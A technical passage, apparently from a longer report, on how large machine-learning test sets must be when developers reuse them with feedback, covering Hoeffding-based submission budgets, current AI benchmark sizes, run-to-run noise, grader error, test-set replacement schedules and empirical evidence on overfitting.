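This matters more now that one application can cover many updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, with the methods for developing and validating them. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The plan would be a natural place to set the total error budget and the rule for dividing it, since the manufacturer has to choose both before the first test.

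## How many submissions can a test set of a given size support?

Many teams already have a test set and want to know how long they can use it. The formulas for the required size also work in reverse. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound together allow at most

N ≤ (δ/2)·exp(2nε²)

possible models, and the kind of feedback determines how quickly a session uses them up.

- **Models finished in advance.** Each submission uses one, so T ≤ (δ/2)·exp(2nε²).
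- **Regular meter.** The tree of possible models grows m-fold with each submission, so T ≤ (2nε² − ln(2m/((m−1)δ)))/ln m.
- **Incremental meter.** T is the largest number for which C(m+T, m) − 1 ≤ (δ/2)·exp(2nε²). For long sessions, it is close to (m!·(δ/2)·exp(2nε²))^(1/m) − (m+1)/2.

The table gives these budgets for five signals at 95% confidence. The last column is for a team that splits its test set into equal parts, uses a new part for each submission and sees every exact score.

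| Examples (n) | Tolerance (points) | Finished in advance | Regular meter | Incremental meter | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 10 | 550 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 81,725 | 6 | 22 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 74 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5 | over 10^20 | 28 | 27,000 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 12 million | 9 | 65 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 2 | over 10^33 | 47 | 11 million | 12 |

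With 500 examples, the formula can't guarantee even one model's score to within five points, because that takes 738. (The two meter columns assume that the team also sees a signal about its baseline. If it doesn't, it can make one more submission, except in the first row.)

Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels practical. With the regular meter, a test set of that size supports 12 to 27 submissions at a tolerance of two points, but only one to five at a tolerance of one point.

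If developers require exact scores, a test set of 10,000 examples with a five-point tolerance supports eight submissions when the team splits the set and six when it reuses the whole set.

### What current benchmarks can support

The benchmarks that AI companies compete on in late 2026 are mostly small. Those in the testing firm Artificial Analysis' main index range from 3,000 factual questions in AA-Omniscience to 40 physics problems, the harder part of the 70 in CritPt v2, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, had 74 in version 3.0, and its developers removed eight for version 4.0. The full Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's page on *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34 tasks, each of which can run for up to 20 hours.

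The table shows the tolerance, in percentage points, that each benchmark supports at 95% confidence if its tasks are independent draws from the population. The last column is for ten submissions on a regular meter with five signals.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | One finished model | Ten finished models | Ten submissions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
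| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 2,500 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| HLE-Diamond | Refined version of the above | 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office software | 657 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software issues | 500 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 132 | 11.8 | 15.1 | 27.5 |
| CritPt v2 | Physics | 70 | 16.2 | 20.7 | 37.8 |
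| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 66 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 38.9 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Long engineering projects | 34 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 54.2 |

None of these benchmarks is large enough to guarantee that ten scores are accurate to within five points once developers react to the results. The four smallest are too small to guarantee even a single finished model's score to within ten points. Even the figures in the last column are optimistic for a public leaderboard, which publishes exact scores to many developers at once.

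The labor each task requires explains much of this. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, software maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the first version. At that rate, the 738 tasks needed to measure one model to within five points would take almost 30,000 hours.

### Sharper intervals for small test sets

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so a team estimating the uncertainty in one finished model's score can often get a narrower range. Many teams report the score plus or minus about two standard errors, although Langford recommends exact binomial intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that the two-standard-error ranges are too narrow. At 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

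They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works roughly as if the model had answered four more questions, two of them correctly. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

On Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks, the two best models scored 34.4% and 33.8%, a difference of less than one task. With one run per task, the Wilson interval for the leader would be about 25% to 46%. That is narrower than Hoeffding's range, but still far too wide to separate the two models.

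These intervals don't correct for feedback. A team could in principle correct for it by giving each possible model a small share of δ, as before, but with ten submissions and five possible signals each, the failure probability allowed per model is only about 4 in a billion. Bowyer and colleagues tested confidence levels only up to 99.5%, and an approximation that works there may fail badly at a much higher level. Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals remain valid at any level.

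### Related questions

All these calculations assume independent examples. Benchmarks often contain several questions about one document, or many variants of one template, and a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, and effective n = n / design effect

Here b is the average number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Every question counts in full when ρ is 0, and each group counts as one question when ρ is 1.

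*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has about 45 variants of each maintenance rule, and ρ averages 0.896 across 30 models. The design effect is therefore about 40, which reduces roughly 5,200 questions to an effective sample size of 127 to 133. For a model with 75% accuracy, the 95% margin of error rises from 1.2 points to 7.5.

Putting the effective n into the budget formulas isn't strictly valid. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the design effect corrects only the variance, so using it in a binomial calculation is a rough heuristic. The same objection applies to using the effective n in Hoeffding's inequality.

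A sound alternative is to treat each group as one example. Each group's average score lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality holds with n equal to the number of groups if the groups are independent draws and count equally. With its roughly 116 rules as the groups, DiagnosticIQ supports a tolerance of 12.6 points for one finished model, compared with 1.9 points if all its questions were independent.

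Some agent benchmarks have very few groups. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks, but they come from four simulated business projects and share files within each project. If results within a project are strongly correlated, the 91 tasks provide little more evidence about new projects than four examples would. Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard uses 15 programs, each in two programming languages, so the effective number of tasks is between 15 and 30. Adjusting standard errors for grouping doesn't solve the problem at this scale, since Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted errors also give intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks.

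### Random variation between runs

An AI agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in 12 combinations of model, software and settings, each ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at a sampling temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic.

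Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this run noise from the noise that comes from choosing one set of questions rather than another. If each of n independent tasks has K runs, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance of the success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term.

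In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, the agent DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. W is then about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, and B + W is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so each source contributes about half of the variance. Going from one run to ten reduces the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.6, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 1.5. Ten runs on the 500 tasks are therefore about as precise as one run on 900 tasks, and no number of runs can be more precise than one run on about 1,000. For Devstral-2, a more consistent agent, the limit is about 680.

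Extra runs of the same tasks don't increase the sample size in the worst-case formulas, because the formulas must also hold for an agent that always gets the same result on a given task. Three runs of Terminal-Bench's 66 tasks still count as 66 examples, not 198.

Extra runs help more when a team compares two similar models on the same tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, so most of the question noise cancels, leaving mainly run noise. Wang's example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run per model and an analysis that ignores the pairing, the smallest difference a team can typically detect is 11 points. Pairing the results lowers this to eight points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between two and four.

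If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two agents requires about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference requires about 36. Even then, the result shows only that one agent is better on those 500 tasks.

Repeated runs also don't undo the effects of feedback. A team should average the runs before the system reports anything, because if a developer sees feedback on each run separately, each run counts as a submission.

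### Unreliable graders

Language models now grade many free-form answers, and they make mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of right ones. A model with true accuracy a then has an expected score of

a(1 − g) + (1 − a)f

If the grader marks 10% of wrong answers as correct (f) and 2% of correct answers as wrong (g), a model with a true accuracy of 50% has an expected score of 54%. Adding tasks makes the measured score more precise but doesn't remove this 4-point error. These grading errors also shrink the differences between models to 88% of their true size, so measuring a true difference as well as with error-free grading takes about 29% more tasks.

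Having the grader judge the same answer again helps little if it repeats its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to these repeated verdicts. With a correlation of 0.5 between verdicts, five verdicts give only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation has to be measured separately for right and wrong answers. Otherwise, a perfect grader's verdicts would seem highly correlated because it always accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.

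The remedy is to correct the grader, or to estimate f and g by having people check a sample of its verdicts. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers fixed 19 tasks whose instructions, software environments or automatic checks were faulty or unreliable.

### F1 and the area under the ROC curve

Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages, which F1 and the AUC are not. Recall, the share of actual positives that a model finds, is an average, but only over the positives. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts with 300 positives, where n for recall is 300.

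For other scores, Renggli and colleagues suggest McDiarmid's inequality. If replacing example i can change the score by at most cᵢ, then

P(|score − expected score| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²))

For accuracy, every cᵢ is 1/n, which gives Hoeffding's inequality again. To apply this to the AUC and F1, suppose the labellers draw exactly P positives and n − P negatives, in the same proportion as in the population.

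**AUC** is the share of positive–negative pairs that the model ranks correctly. Replacing one of the P positives affects only the pairs that include it, so the AUC changes by at most 1/P. Replacing one of the n − P negatives changes it by at most 1/(n − P). Over all n examples, the squares of these limits add up to 1/P + 1/(n − P), so the budget formulas hold with P(n − P)/n in place of n. This effective size is n/4 if half the examples are positive and 0.09n if 10% are.

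**F1.** In the formula 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), the denominator is never smaller than P.

1. Replacing a positive can at most turn a missed case into a found one, or the reverse. This changes F1 by at most 2/P.
2. Replacing a negative can add or remove one false positive, which changes F1 by at most 1/(2P).
3. The squares add up to at most 4/P + (n − P)/(4P²). For accuracy the sum is 1/n, so F1 needs 8.5 times as many examples when half are positive and 62.5 times as many when 10% are.

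The table compares the three scores at a five-point tolerance and 95% confidence.

| Score | Share of positives | Examples for one finished model | Regular meter's budget with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | any | 738 | 28 |
| AUC | 50% | 3,000 | 5 |
| AUC | 10% | 8,200 | 0 |
| F1 | 50% | 6,300 | 1 |
| F1 | 10% | 46,000 | 0 |

The F1 figures are conservative, because one example can change the score by as much as 2/P only when the model finds almost no positives. They also bound how far the test score can be from its expected value, which differs slightly from the population's F1 because F1 is a ratio.

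Anglin estimates the uncertainty of a single finished model's F1 score with a bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the test set. Ordinary bootstrap intervals are unreliable for small samples and high scores, so Anglin first adds one or two artificial cases each of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The resulting intervals are more accurate in simulations, but they don't provide the worst-case guarantee that a budget of adaptive submissions requires.

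## When should the test set be replaced?

A team that needs more submissions than one test set can support has to work in several sessions, each with its own test set. When the number of submissions reaches the limit, T, ease.ml/ci emails a request for a new test set, and the developers can have the old one.

Renggli and colleagues suggest reusing a retired test set as a validation set. Unless the population has changed, it has the same distribution as the next test set, while the original validation data may not. In the telecommunications project, for example, the developers could have studied real anomalies from a retired test set instead of injected ones.

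When a new session begins, the old test set has already shaped the current model, and the developers may even have trained on it. This doesn't weaken the new guarantee or change the required size, because the labellers draw the new examples independently of everything that came before. Drawing a new test set for every submission is safe for the same reason.

Two mistakes in building the new test set can make its scores unreliable. If the labellers reuse old cases or close copies of them, a model trained on the retired set may have memorised the answers. If they pick cases that the current model gets wrong, the new set will be harder than the population and its scores will be too low.

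### What should end a session?

The simplest rule is to replace the test set after a fixed number of submissions, but this treats every submission as equally informative. With pass or fail feedback, a team can instead end the session after a certain number of acceptances.

ease.ml/ci's hybrid mode, which ends the session at the first pass, needs only the size for models finished in advance. For a condition that nearly every model meets, it can end the session at the first failure instead.

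*TAME* allows up to k acceptances, so a session of at most T rounds has at most (T + 1)^k patterns of acceptances. This adds k·ln(T + 1) to the logarithm in the size formula, or 26.5 for T = 200 and k = 5. Covering all pass or fail histories would instead add 200·ln 2, or about 139. At a tolerance of one percentage point, each unit added to the logarithm increases the required test set by 5,000 examples.

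The table compares the rules for at most 200 submissions, with ε = δ = 0.01 and one new version per round. Its test set sizes are based on exact counts of the possible models. For five acceptances, this gives 135,000 examples instead of the 186,000 from *TAME*'s formula. The last two columns divide the size of the test set by the average number of submissions it would serve.

| The session ends after | Examples per set | Labels per submission if 5% pass | Labels per submission if 20% pass |
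|---|---|---|---|
| 200 submissions | 720,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| The first pass | 53,000 | 2,650 | 10,600 |
| The fifth pass | 135,000 | 1,360 | 5,400 |
| Every submission | 53,000 | 53,000 | 53,000 |

Replacing the test set at the fifth pass takes less labelling than replacing it after a fixed number of submissions, as long as fewer than about 13% of submissions pass. But nobody knows in advance when the fifth pass will come, so the labellers should have the next set ready early and keep it secret.

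The REUSE procedure of Sun and colleagues needs no end date because it requires stronger evidence after each accepted submission. A team using it could replace the test set once the smallest gain the procedure can detect is larger than the gains the team still expects.

These counts are for the worst case, and ordinary development may produce much smaller errors. In one of *TAME*'s experiments, a small language model rewrote a prompt 100 times, and the system kept each rewrite that raised the score on a fixed hidden set. The final score overstated the true gain by 4.6 points when the set had 60 tasks and by 1.1 points when it had 240, and the 1.1 points could be due to chance. For 11 kept rewrites and 240 tasks, *TAME*'s formula allows an error of about 70 points.

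### A new test set for every version

Two papers from November 2026 propose drawing new test cases for every version. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) studies registries of "skills", files of instructions that an AI agent reads before a task. The registry runs the agent with and without each skill and lists the skill if it helps. It generates the test tasks from a random seed that nobody can know until the author has submitted the skill.

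New tasks prevent an author from fitting the test, but they don't prevent an author from trying again until a useless skill passes by luck. In simulations, a useless skill had a 42.4% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts when every test used the same error level. If attempt k passes with probability σ_k, the chance that every attempt fails is

(1 − σ₁)(1 − σ₂)(1 − σ₃)… ≤ exp(−(σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …))

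If the sum of the error levels over all attempts is infinite, the author is certain to succeed eventually. The registry therefore has to lower the error level from one attempt to the next fast enough to keep the sum finite. Chettupalli and Dingari made the levels proportional to 1/k^1.6, which reduced the chance of a false pass in 20 attempts to 2.4%.

The same rule applies to accurate scores. If version j is allowed a failure probability of 6δ/(π²j²), the total never exceeds δ, however many versions follow. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first version needs 29,000 new examples, the tenth 52,000 and the hundredth 75,000. A team that knows it will stop at 20 versions can divide δ equally among them and use about 41,500 new examples for each.

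*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) also makes the error levels proportional to 1/j², where j increases with every test and never goes back to 1, even after a rejection or a return to an earlier version. If it did, a team could start again with the full error budget whenever it changed its approach.

Lonkar's procedure also takes a second new sample for each version to check whether the automatic grader scores that version too high. In a simulation, the grader overrated every update by 25 points, and the harmful updates lowered performance by 10. Without the second sample, the procedure accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, however many tasks it used. With the second sample, it accepted no harmful updates, but at 5,000 tasks per sample it also rejected about a third of the good updates, each of which improved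 performance by 25 points. At 20,000 tasks per sample, it accepted all the good updates.

New samples are practical when a program can generate and grade the tasks and the question is only whether a change helps. Chettupalli and Dingari's test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With Claude Haiku 5.5, it accepted two helpful skills after 28 and 52 tasks and took 186 to 209 tasks to reject skills that didn't help. Each of their live studies cost less than $10.

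Small improvements take many more tasks to confirm. *TAME* simulated runs of 300 decisions, each using new tasks in six categories. With 100 tasks per category, its guarantee required such a large measured gain that only one edit passed in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 per category, or 36 million tasks per run, the system achieved 86% of the gain possible with perfect measurement when the categories conflicted moderately.

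### How long should a session be?

For the regular meter with five signals and ε = δ = 0.01, a test set needs about 27,600 labelled examples plus 8,050 for each submission. Longer sessions spread the fixed 27,600 over more submissions, so the number of labels per submission falls towards 8,050.

| Submissions per set | Size of the set, regular meter | Labels per submission, regular meter | Labels per submission, incremental meter | Labels per submission, new set each time |
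|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67,800 | 13,600 | 10,800 | 34,500 |
| 10 | 108,000 | 10,800 | 6,650 | 38,000 |
| 20 | 189,000 | 9,400 | 4,050 | 41,500 |
| 50 | 430,000 | 8,600 | 2,040 | 46,100 |
| 100 | 832,000 | 8,300 | 1,180 | 49,500 |

With the regular meter, most of the possible saving in labels per submission comes early. Going from 10 submissions to 100 reduces the labels needed per submission by less than a quarter, but the team needs almost eight times as many labels before it can test the first model. With the incremental meter, the number of labels per submission keeps falling, so there is a much stronger reason to keep a session going.

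Many of ease.ml/ci's users objected to labelling everything in advance. Labelling only the cases where two models disagree spreads the work over the session, but the team should still collect all the cases at the start so that they come from the same population. By the end of a long session, the collected cases may no longer represent current ones.

A leak also wastes more labels when the set is large. Suppose test examples have a 1% chance of leaking after each submission, and the team notices any leak and discards the set. A set built for 100 submissions would then serve only 63 on average, using about 13,100 labels per submission. A set built for about 25 submissions would use the fewest labels per submission, 10,300.

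The budget of 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 evaluations, which Renggli and colleagues consider reasonable, assumes roughly one new model per day for a month. Two to four engineers could then label the next test set in one day each month. This comes to between 940 and 1,900 labels per submission, far fewer than a one-point tolerance requires with the regular meter. At 99% confidence, the budget supports these tolerances over 32 submissions:

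- **Regular meter with five signals:** 2.2 to 3.1 points.
- **Pass or fail feedback:** 1.5 to 2.1 points.
- **Incremental meter with five signals:** 1.2 to 1.7 points.

### Guarantees over many sessions

With a 99% guarantee for each monthly session, the chance that at least one of the year's 12 sessions has a score outside the tolerance can be as high as 11.4%. To keep that chance to 1%, the team gives each session a failure probability of δ/12. At a tolerance of one point, this adds ln 12/(2ε²), or about 12,400 examples, to every set. With ten submissions per session, each set grows from 108,000 to 120,500 examples.

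A team that doesn't know how many sessions will follow can give session r the share δ/(r(r + 1)). The twelfth set then needs about 25,200 extra examples instead of 12,400. Earlier sets need fewer, and the first needs only 3,500 extra.

The 12 sets contain 1.45 million examples in total. One set for all 120 submissions would need 993,000, so working in sessions takes 46% more examples, but the team can start with only 120,500 labeled examples, and its data is never more than a month old.

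The team needs the combined guarantee, which requires extra labels, if it picks the best model of the whole year or reports that every accepted change was an improvement. If it only needs to know how well the current model performs, a guarantee for the current session is enough.

### Replacing part of the test set

A team can also replace a few examples at a time. Suppose it divides the test set into ten equal blocks and, after each submission, exchanges the oldest block for a new one. Every example then serves for ten submissions. The argument that counts feedback histories still works:

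1. The oldest block in use has influenced at most nine earlier signals, and the newer blocks have influenced fewer.
2. Signals from before that block arrived contain no information about any example now in the set.
3. Only the last nine signals can therefore connect the next model to the current examples. With five possible signals, this allows 5⁹ models, or about 1.95 million.
4. Hoeffding's inequality covers each of these models, and the union bound adds up the failure probabilities over all submissions.

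For ten submissions with ε = δ = 0.01, the set needs about 110,000 examples, almost as many as when the team replaces the whole set at once. For 120 submissions, it needs 123,000. After the first set, the labellers provide about 11,000 to 12,000 new examples per submission instead of a large batch every tenth submission. The developers can receive each retired block immediately because it is independent of the blocks that remain.

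The team has to choose the blocks before it sees any results. If it removes the cases that recent models got wrong, or adds cases it expects to be difficult, the set is no longer a random sample of the population.

Adding new cases without removing old ones gives weaker protection than replacing them. Suppose developers have overfitted a test set by ten points and the labellers double its size. The current model's score will still be about five points too high, because its score on the old half is ten points too high. Developers also keep whatever they learned about the old half from earlier scores. Reporting the score on the new half alone would be better.

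### When the population changes

The guarantee applies to the population the labellers drew the test set from. If different cases replace a share d of that population, a model's true accuracy can change by up to d, so the total tolerance becomes ε + d. For example, if half a percent of the cases change each week and the team can accept two extra percentage points of error, it must replace the test set within four weeks, even if it has submissions left.

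To measure the change, Renggli and colleagues suggest reversing the usual procedure by keeping one model fixed and testing it on a series of new samples. Nobody adjusts the model in response to its scores, so this needs no correction for feedback. Estimating its accuracy to within two percentage points on all 12 monthly samples, with 99% confidence, takes about 9,700 examples per sample.

Another option is to reweight the old examples. Taskazan, Navratil and colleagues (2020), in *Not Your Grandfather's Test Set*, grouped similar cases and gave more weight to groups that had become more common in current, unlabelled data. They also recorded how often a model was right at each level of confidence and used this to predict its accuracy on the current data. In experiments with images, bank marketing and credit-card defaults, these methods reduced the labelling needed for a given accuracy by 80%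 to 100%.

Both methods assume that only the mix of cases changes. If fraudsters adopt a new method that makes fraudulent payments look like ordinary ones, the team will get the wrong answer however it weights the old labels. Taskazan and colleagues left theoretical analysis to future work, so their results have no theoretical guarantee.

Weighting also makes the test set less precise. In the most extreme of their tests, one kind of case made up 90% of the old data and 10% of the current data. With 10,000 old examples, the other kind has 1,000 examples but counts for 90% of the weighted score. Hoeffding's inequality gives this set the same precision as about 1,230 ordinary examples. If the shares had changed from 60% and 40% to 40% and 60%, the set would have been as precise as about 8,600 ordinary examples.

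### Comparing scores from different test sets

Suppose the best model of one session scored 88%, and the first model of the next session scores 86% on the new test set. The new model may still be better, because the new cases may be harder. The team can check by running the old model on the new set. If the old model scores 85%, the new model is ahead by one point on the same cases. If both test sets have a one-point tolerance, the old model's three-point drop also shows that the new population is at least one point harder for that model.

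A comparison against a stored score can be useless. When Chettupalli and Dingari simulated comparisons with an outdated baseline, skills with no benefit passed 65% to 99% of the time, even under otherwise valid statistical tests. They recommend running both versions at the same time on the same tasks, because an AI provider may also change the underlying model between runs.

Old models add almost nothing to the number of possible models, since the team finished them before the labellers drew the new set. But if the developers see the old models' scores on the new set during the session, those scores are feedback. The team can avoid this by scoring the old models after the session ends or on a separate sample, which only needs to be large enough for models finished in advance.

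A team that keeps only its latest model for comparison can miss a slow decline. In an example from *TAME* with two categories of tasks, each update may lower a category's score by at most two points from the current version. Over 25 updates, one category falls from 80% to 32.5%, while the average rises every time. Comparing each update with the starting model keeps that category at 48% or above. In *TAME*'s experiments with a language model, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 13 of the 30 runs that checked only the average. This happened in none of the 30 runs that also compared each category with its starting level or its best level so far.

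If the team needs a new reference model, Lonkar recommends a "bridge test" that compares it directly with the old one on new cases. The permitted losses add up across replacements. If three replacements each allow a loss of one point and the current tolerance is two points, no accepted version can be more than five points worse than the original reference model. This sum is valid only if the population stays the same.

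### How renewed benchmarks set their schedules

Several public benchmarks now replace or add questions regularly:

- *LiveBench* replaces all its questions every six months and delays publishing the newest ones.
- LiveMathematicianBench adds questions from new mathematics papers every month and reports accuracy for each month separately. In 2026 it listed its last update as 23 March.
- LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests. According to systems-analysis.ru, its latest public release on 10 July 2026 was version 6.
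- *LiveSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for financial information, updates the answers to its questions every day.

These schedules follow the calendar or the arrival of new material, and none depends on the number of submissions. *LiveBench* gives contamination as its reason for renewing questions. Delaying the questions' publication prevents developers from training on them, but it doesn't limit what developers learn from scores.

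The number of submissions between updates can matter more than how much time passes. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 independent questions and scores 100 models before the next update. If no developer reacts to a score, all 100 scores are accurate to within 6.4 points with 95% confidence. If one developer makes ten submissions and sees the exact score after each, the worst-case margin of error for those ten scores is about 18 points.

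Updating only the answers doesn't create a new test set in the sense used here. *LiveSearch* keeps a fixed pool of questions, so developers can still adapt to the kinds of questions their agents get wrong. It scores each past run against the answers saved for the date of that run, which keeps old results reproducible but doesn't make results from different days comparable.

LiveCodeBench gives the date of each problem, so evaluators can choose problems that appeared after a model's training data ended or after its release. Only problems that appeared after the release are guaranteed not to have influenced the model. Developers can finish training a model in January, test it on February's problems and adjust it before releasing it in March. February's problems would then have influenced the model even though they weren't in its training data.

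The organisers of many public benchmarks don't have enough control to enforce a submission budget. Once the questions and answers are public, developers can test as many versions as they like on their own computers, and the organisers can't count them. To enforce a limit, the organisers would have to keep the current questions secret, score every model themselves and link each submission to its developer.

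## Do reused test sets overfit as much in practice as the bounds allow?

People reused benchmarks for years, but models overfitted to them far less than the worst-case bounds allow. The evidence on AI agents is newer and more mixed, partly because agents run more experiments and often grade their own work.

### Kaggle competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examines 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. During a competition, Kaggle publishes each submission's score on the public part of the test set. Scores on the private part stay hidden until the end, when they decide the winner. Most competitions split the test set at random, so both parts come from the same population. The difference between a submission's two scores therefore estimates distributional overfitting.

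In the accuracy competition with the most submissions, 35,247, public and private scores stayed close even among the top tenth of submissions. In the second largest, which had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, the public scores of the top tenth were about one percentage point too high. If that many models had all been finished before any was scored, the formula would allow an error of 1.1 points at 95% confidence. A majority vote of as many random guesses would raise the public score by about 20 points on a yes-or-no task of the same size.

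There were signs of mild overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how likely each gap would be if only the random split had caused it. Unexpectedly large gaps were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which had the least chance to adapt to the test set. But the calculation treats every submission as if it had its own random split, so groups of similar models can distort the pattern.

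Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps:

- One had public and private parts that did not come from the same distribution.
- One had about 4,000 test examples, all recorded from seven people.
- One had only 90 public examples.
- Two had only 209 and 100 private examples.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as overfitting through feedback, because the gaps narrowed among the very best submissions. With 100 examples, even a single finished model's score can be off by 13.6 points at 95% confidence, so sampling error alone could explain a large gap. These competitions can't show whether small test sets overfit more, although a small public set makes an attack easier. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study.

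### Lower accuracy, similar rankings

A benchmark can overstate every model's accuracy and still rank the models correctly. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, accuracy fell (by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10), but the order of the models stayed nearly the same. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If later models had improved mainly by fitting the old examples, each point gained on the old sets should have corresponded to less than one point on the new ones.

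On Kaggle, the ranking can change a lot even when scores are accurate, because many competitors have almost the same score and small random errors reorder them. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their analysis for this reason.

### Why the errors may be small

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each would change the required test set size in a different way.

**Similar models.** *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracies alone would imply. Suppose that for every model a developer could build, there are at most 5% of cases where only one of that model and a fixed reference model is right. The developer could then measure the reference model's accuracy and how much each later model's accuracy differs from it. For 100 submissions with five signals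 and ε = δ = 0.01, this takes about 350,000 examples instead of 820,000. For ten submissions it saves nothing, because the combined error of the two measurements must stay within one percentage point. The assumption must also hold for models the developer could have built but didn't, and the ImageNet evidence covers only models that researchers built.

Feldman and colleagues also proved that attacks weaken as the number of classes, c, grows. If the attacker starts with no information about the labels, T accuracy scores on a test set of n cases allow overfitting of at most about the larger of √(T/(cn)) and T/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 classes and a one-point tolerance, the required test set could be up to about 100 times smaller. But the attack with random routers showed that extra classes do little to hinder an attacker who can narrow each case to two likely answers.

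**Limited use of feedback.** A developer who gradually forgets old results, like the progressive analyst described earlier, may need a much smaller test set. A team can calculate the required size only if it knows how quickly the developer forgets.

**Short descriptions.** Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, imagine explaining a model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If k bits are enough, the model is one of at most 2^k possibilities, and the required size is

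n ≥ [k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)]/(2ε²)

The number of submissions no longer appears in the bound. With ε = δ = 0.01, a model that can be described in 100 bits needs a test set of 373,000 examples, even if the developer found it after seeing 1,000 pass or fail results. A bound that counts the possible feedback histories instead would require about 3.5 million.

### Can AI agents' strategies fit into a short prompt?

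Bertran and colleagues tested the last explanation on AI agents, which can start again with no memory of an earlier session. They used Claude Opus in three roles on eight datasets, including census records, images and text:

1. An explorer repeatedly changed a training program and saw only the score of each model on a hidden test set.
2. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, a compressor described its strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
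3. A reproducer built a new model from that prompt and the training data. It could not see the explorer's code or any test scores.

A gain that depends on peculiarities of the test examples should disappear at the last step, because a short prompt can't hold enough detail about them. With 32-token prompts, the reproducers came within 5% (relative) of the explorer's result at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With an empty prompt, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first model, so the prompts contained useful information. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 non-default choices still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to eight.

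The explorers' scores also stayed close to those on separate holdout data. This is limited evidence against overfitting, because some test sets had at least 20,000 examples and the explorers made at most several hundred submissions. Even deliberately overfitting by taking a majority vote of 300 random guesses would raise the score by only about four percentage points on 20,000 yes-or-no examples.

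Limiting prompts to a short length isn't enough to make the required test set small. Bertran and colleagues count up to about 10^165 prompts of at most 32 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the measured score is within one percentage point for all of them at once would take about 1.9 million examples. Most of those prompts are nonsense, so a team could reserve more of δ for plausible ones, but how to divide it is an open question. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

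#### One bit of feedback

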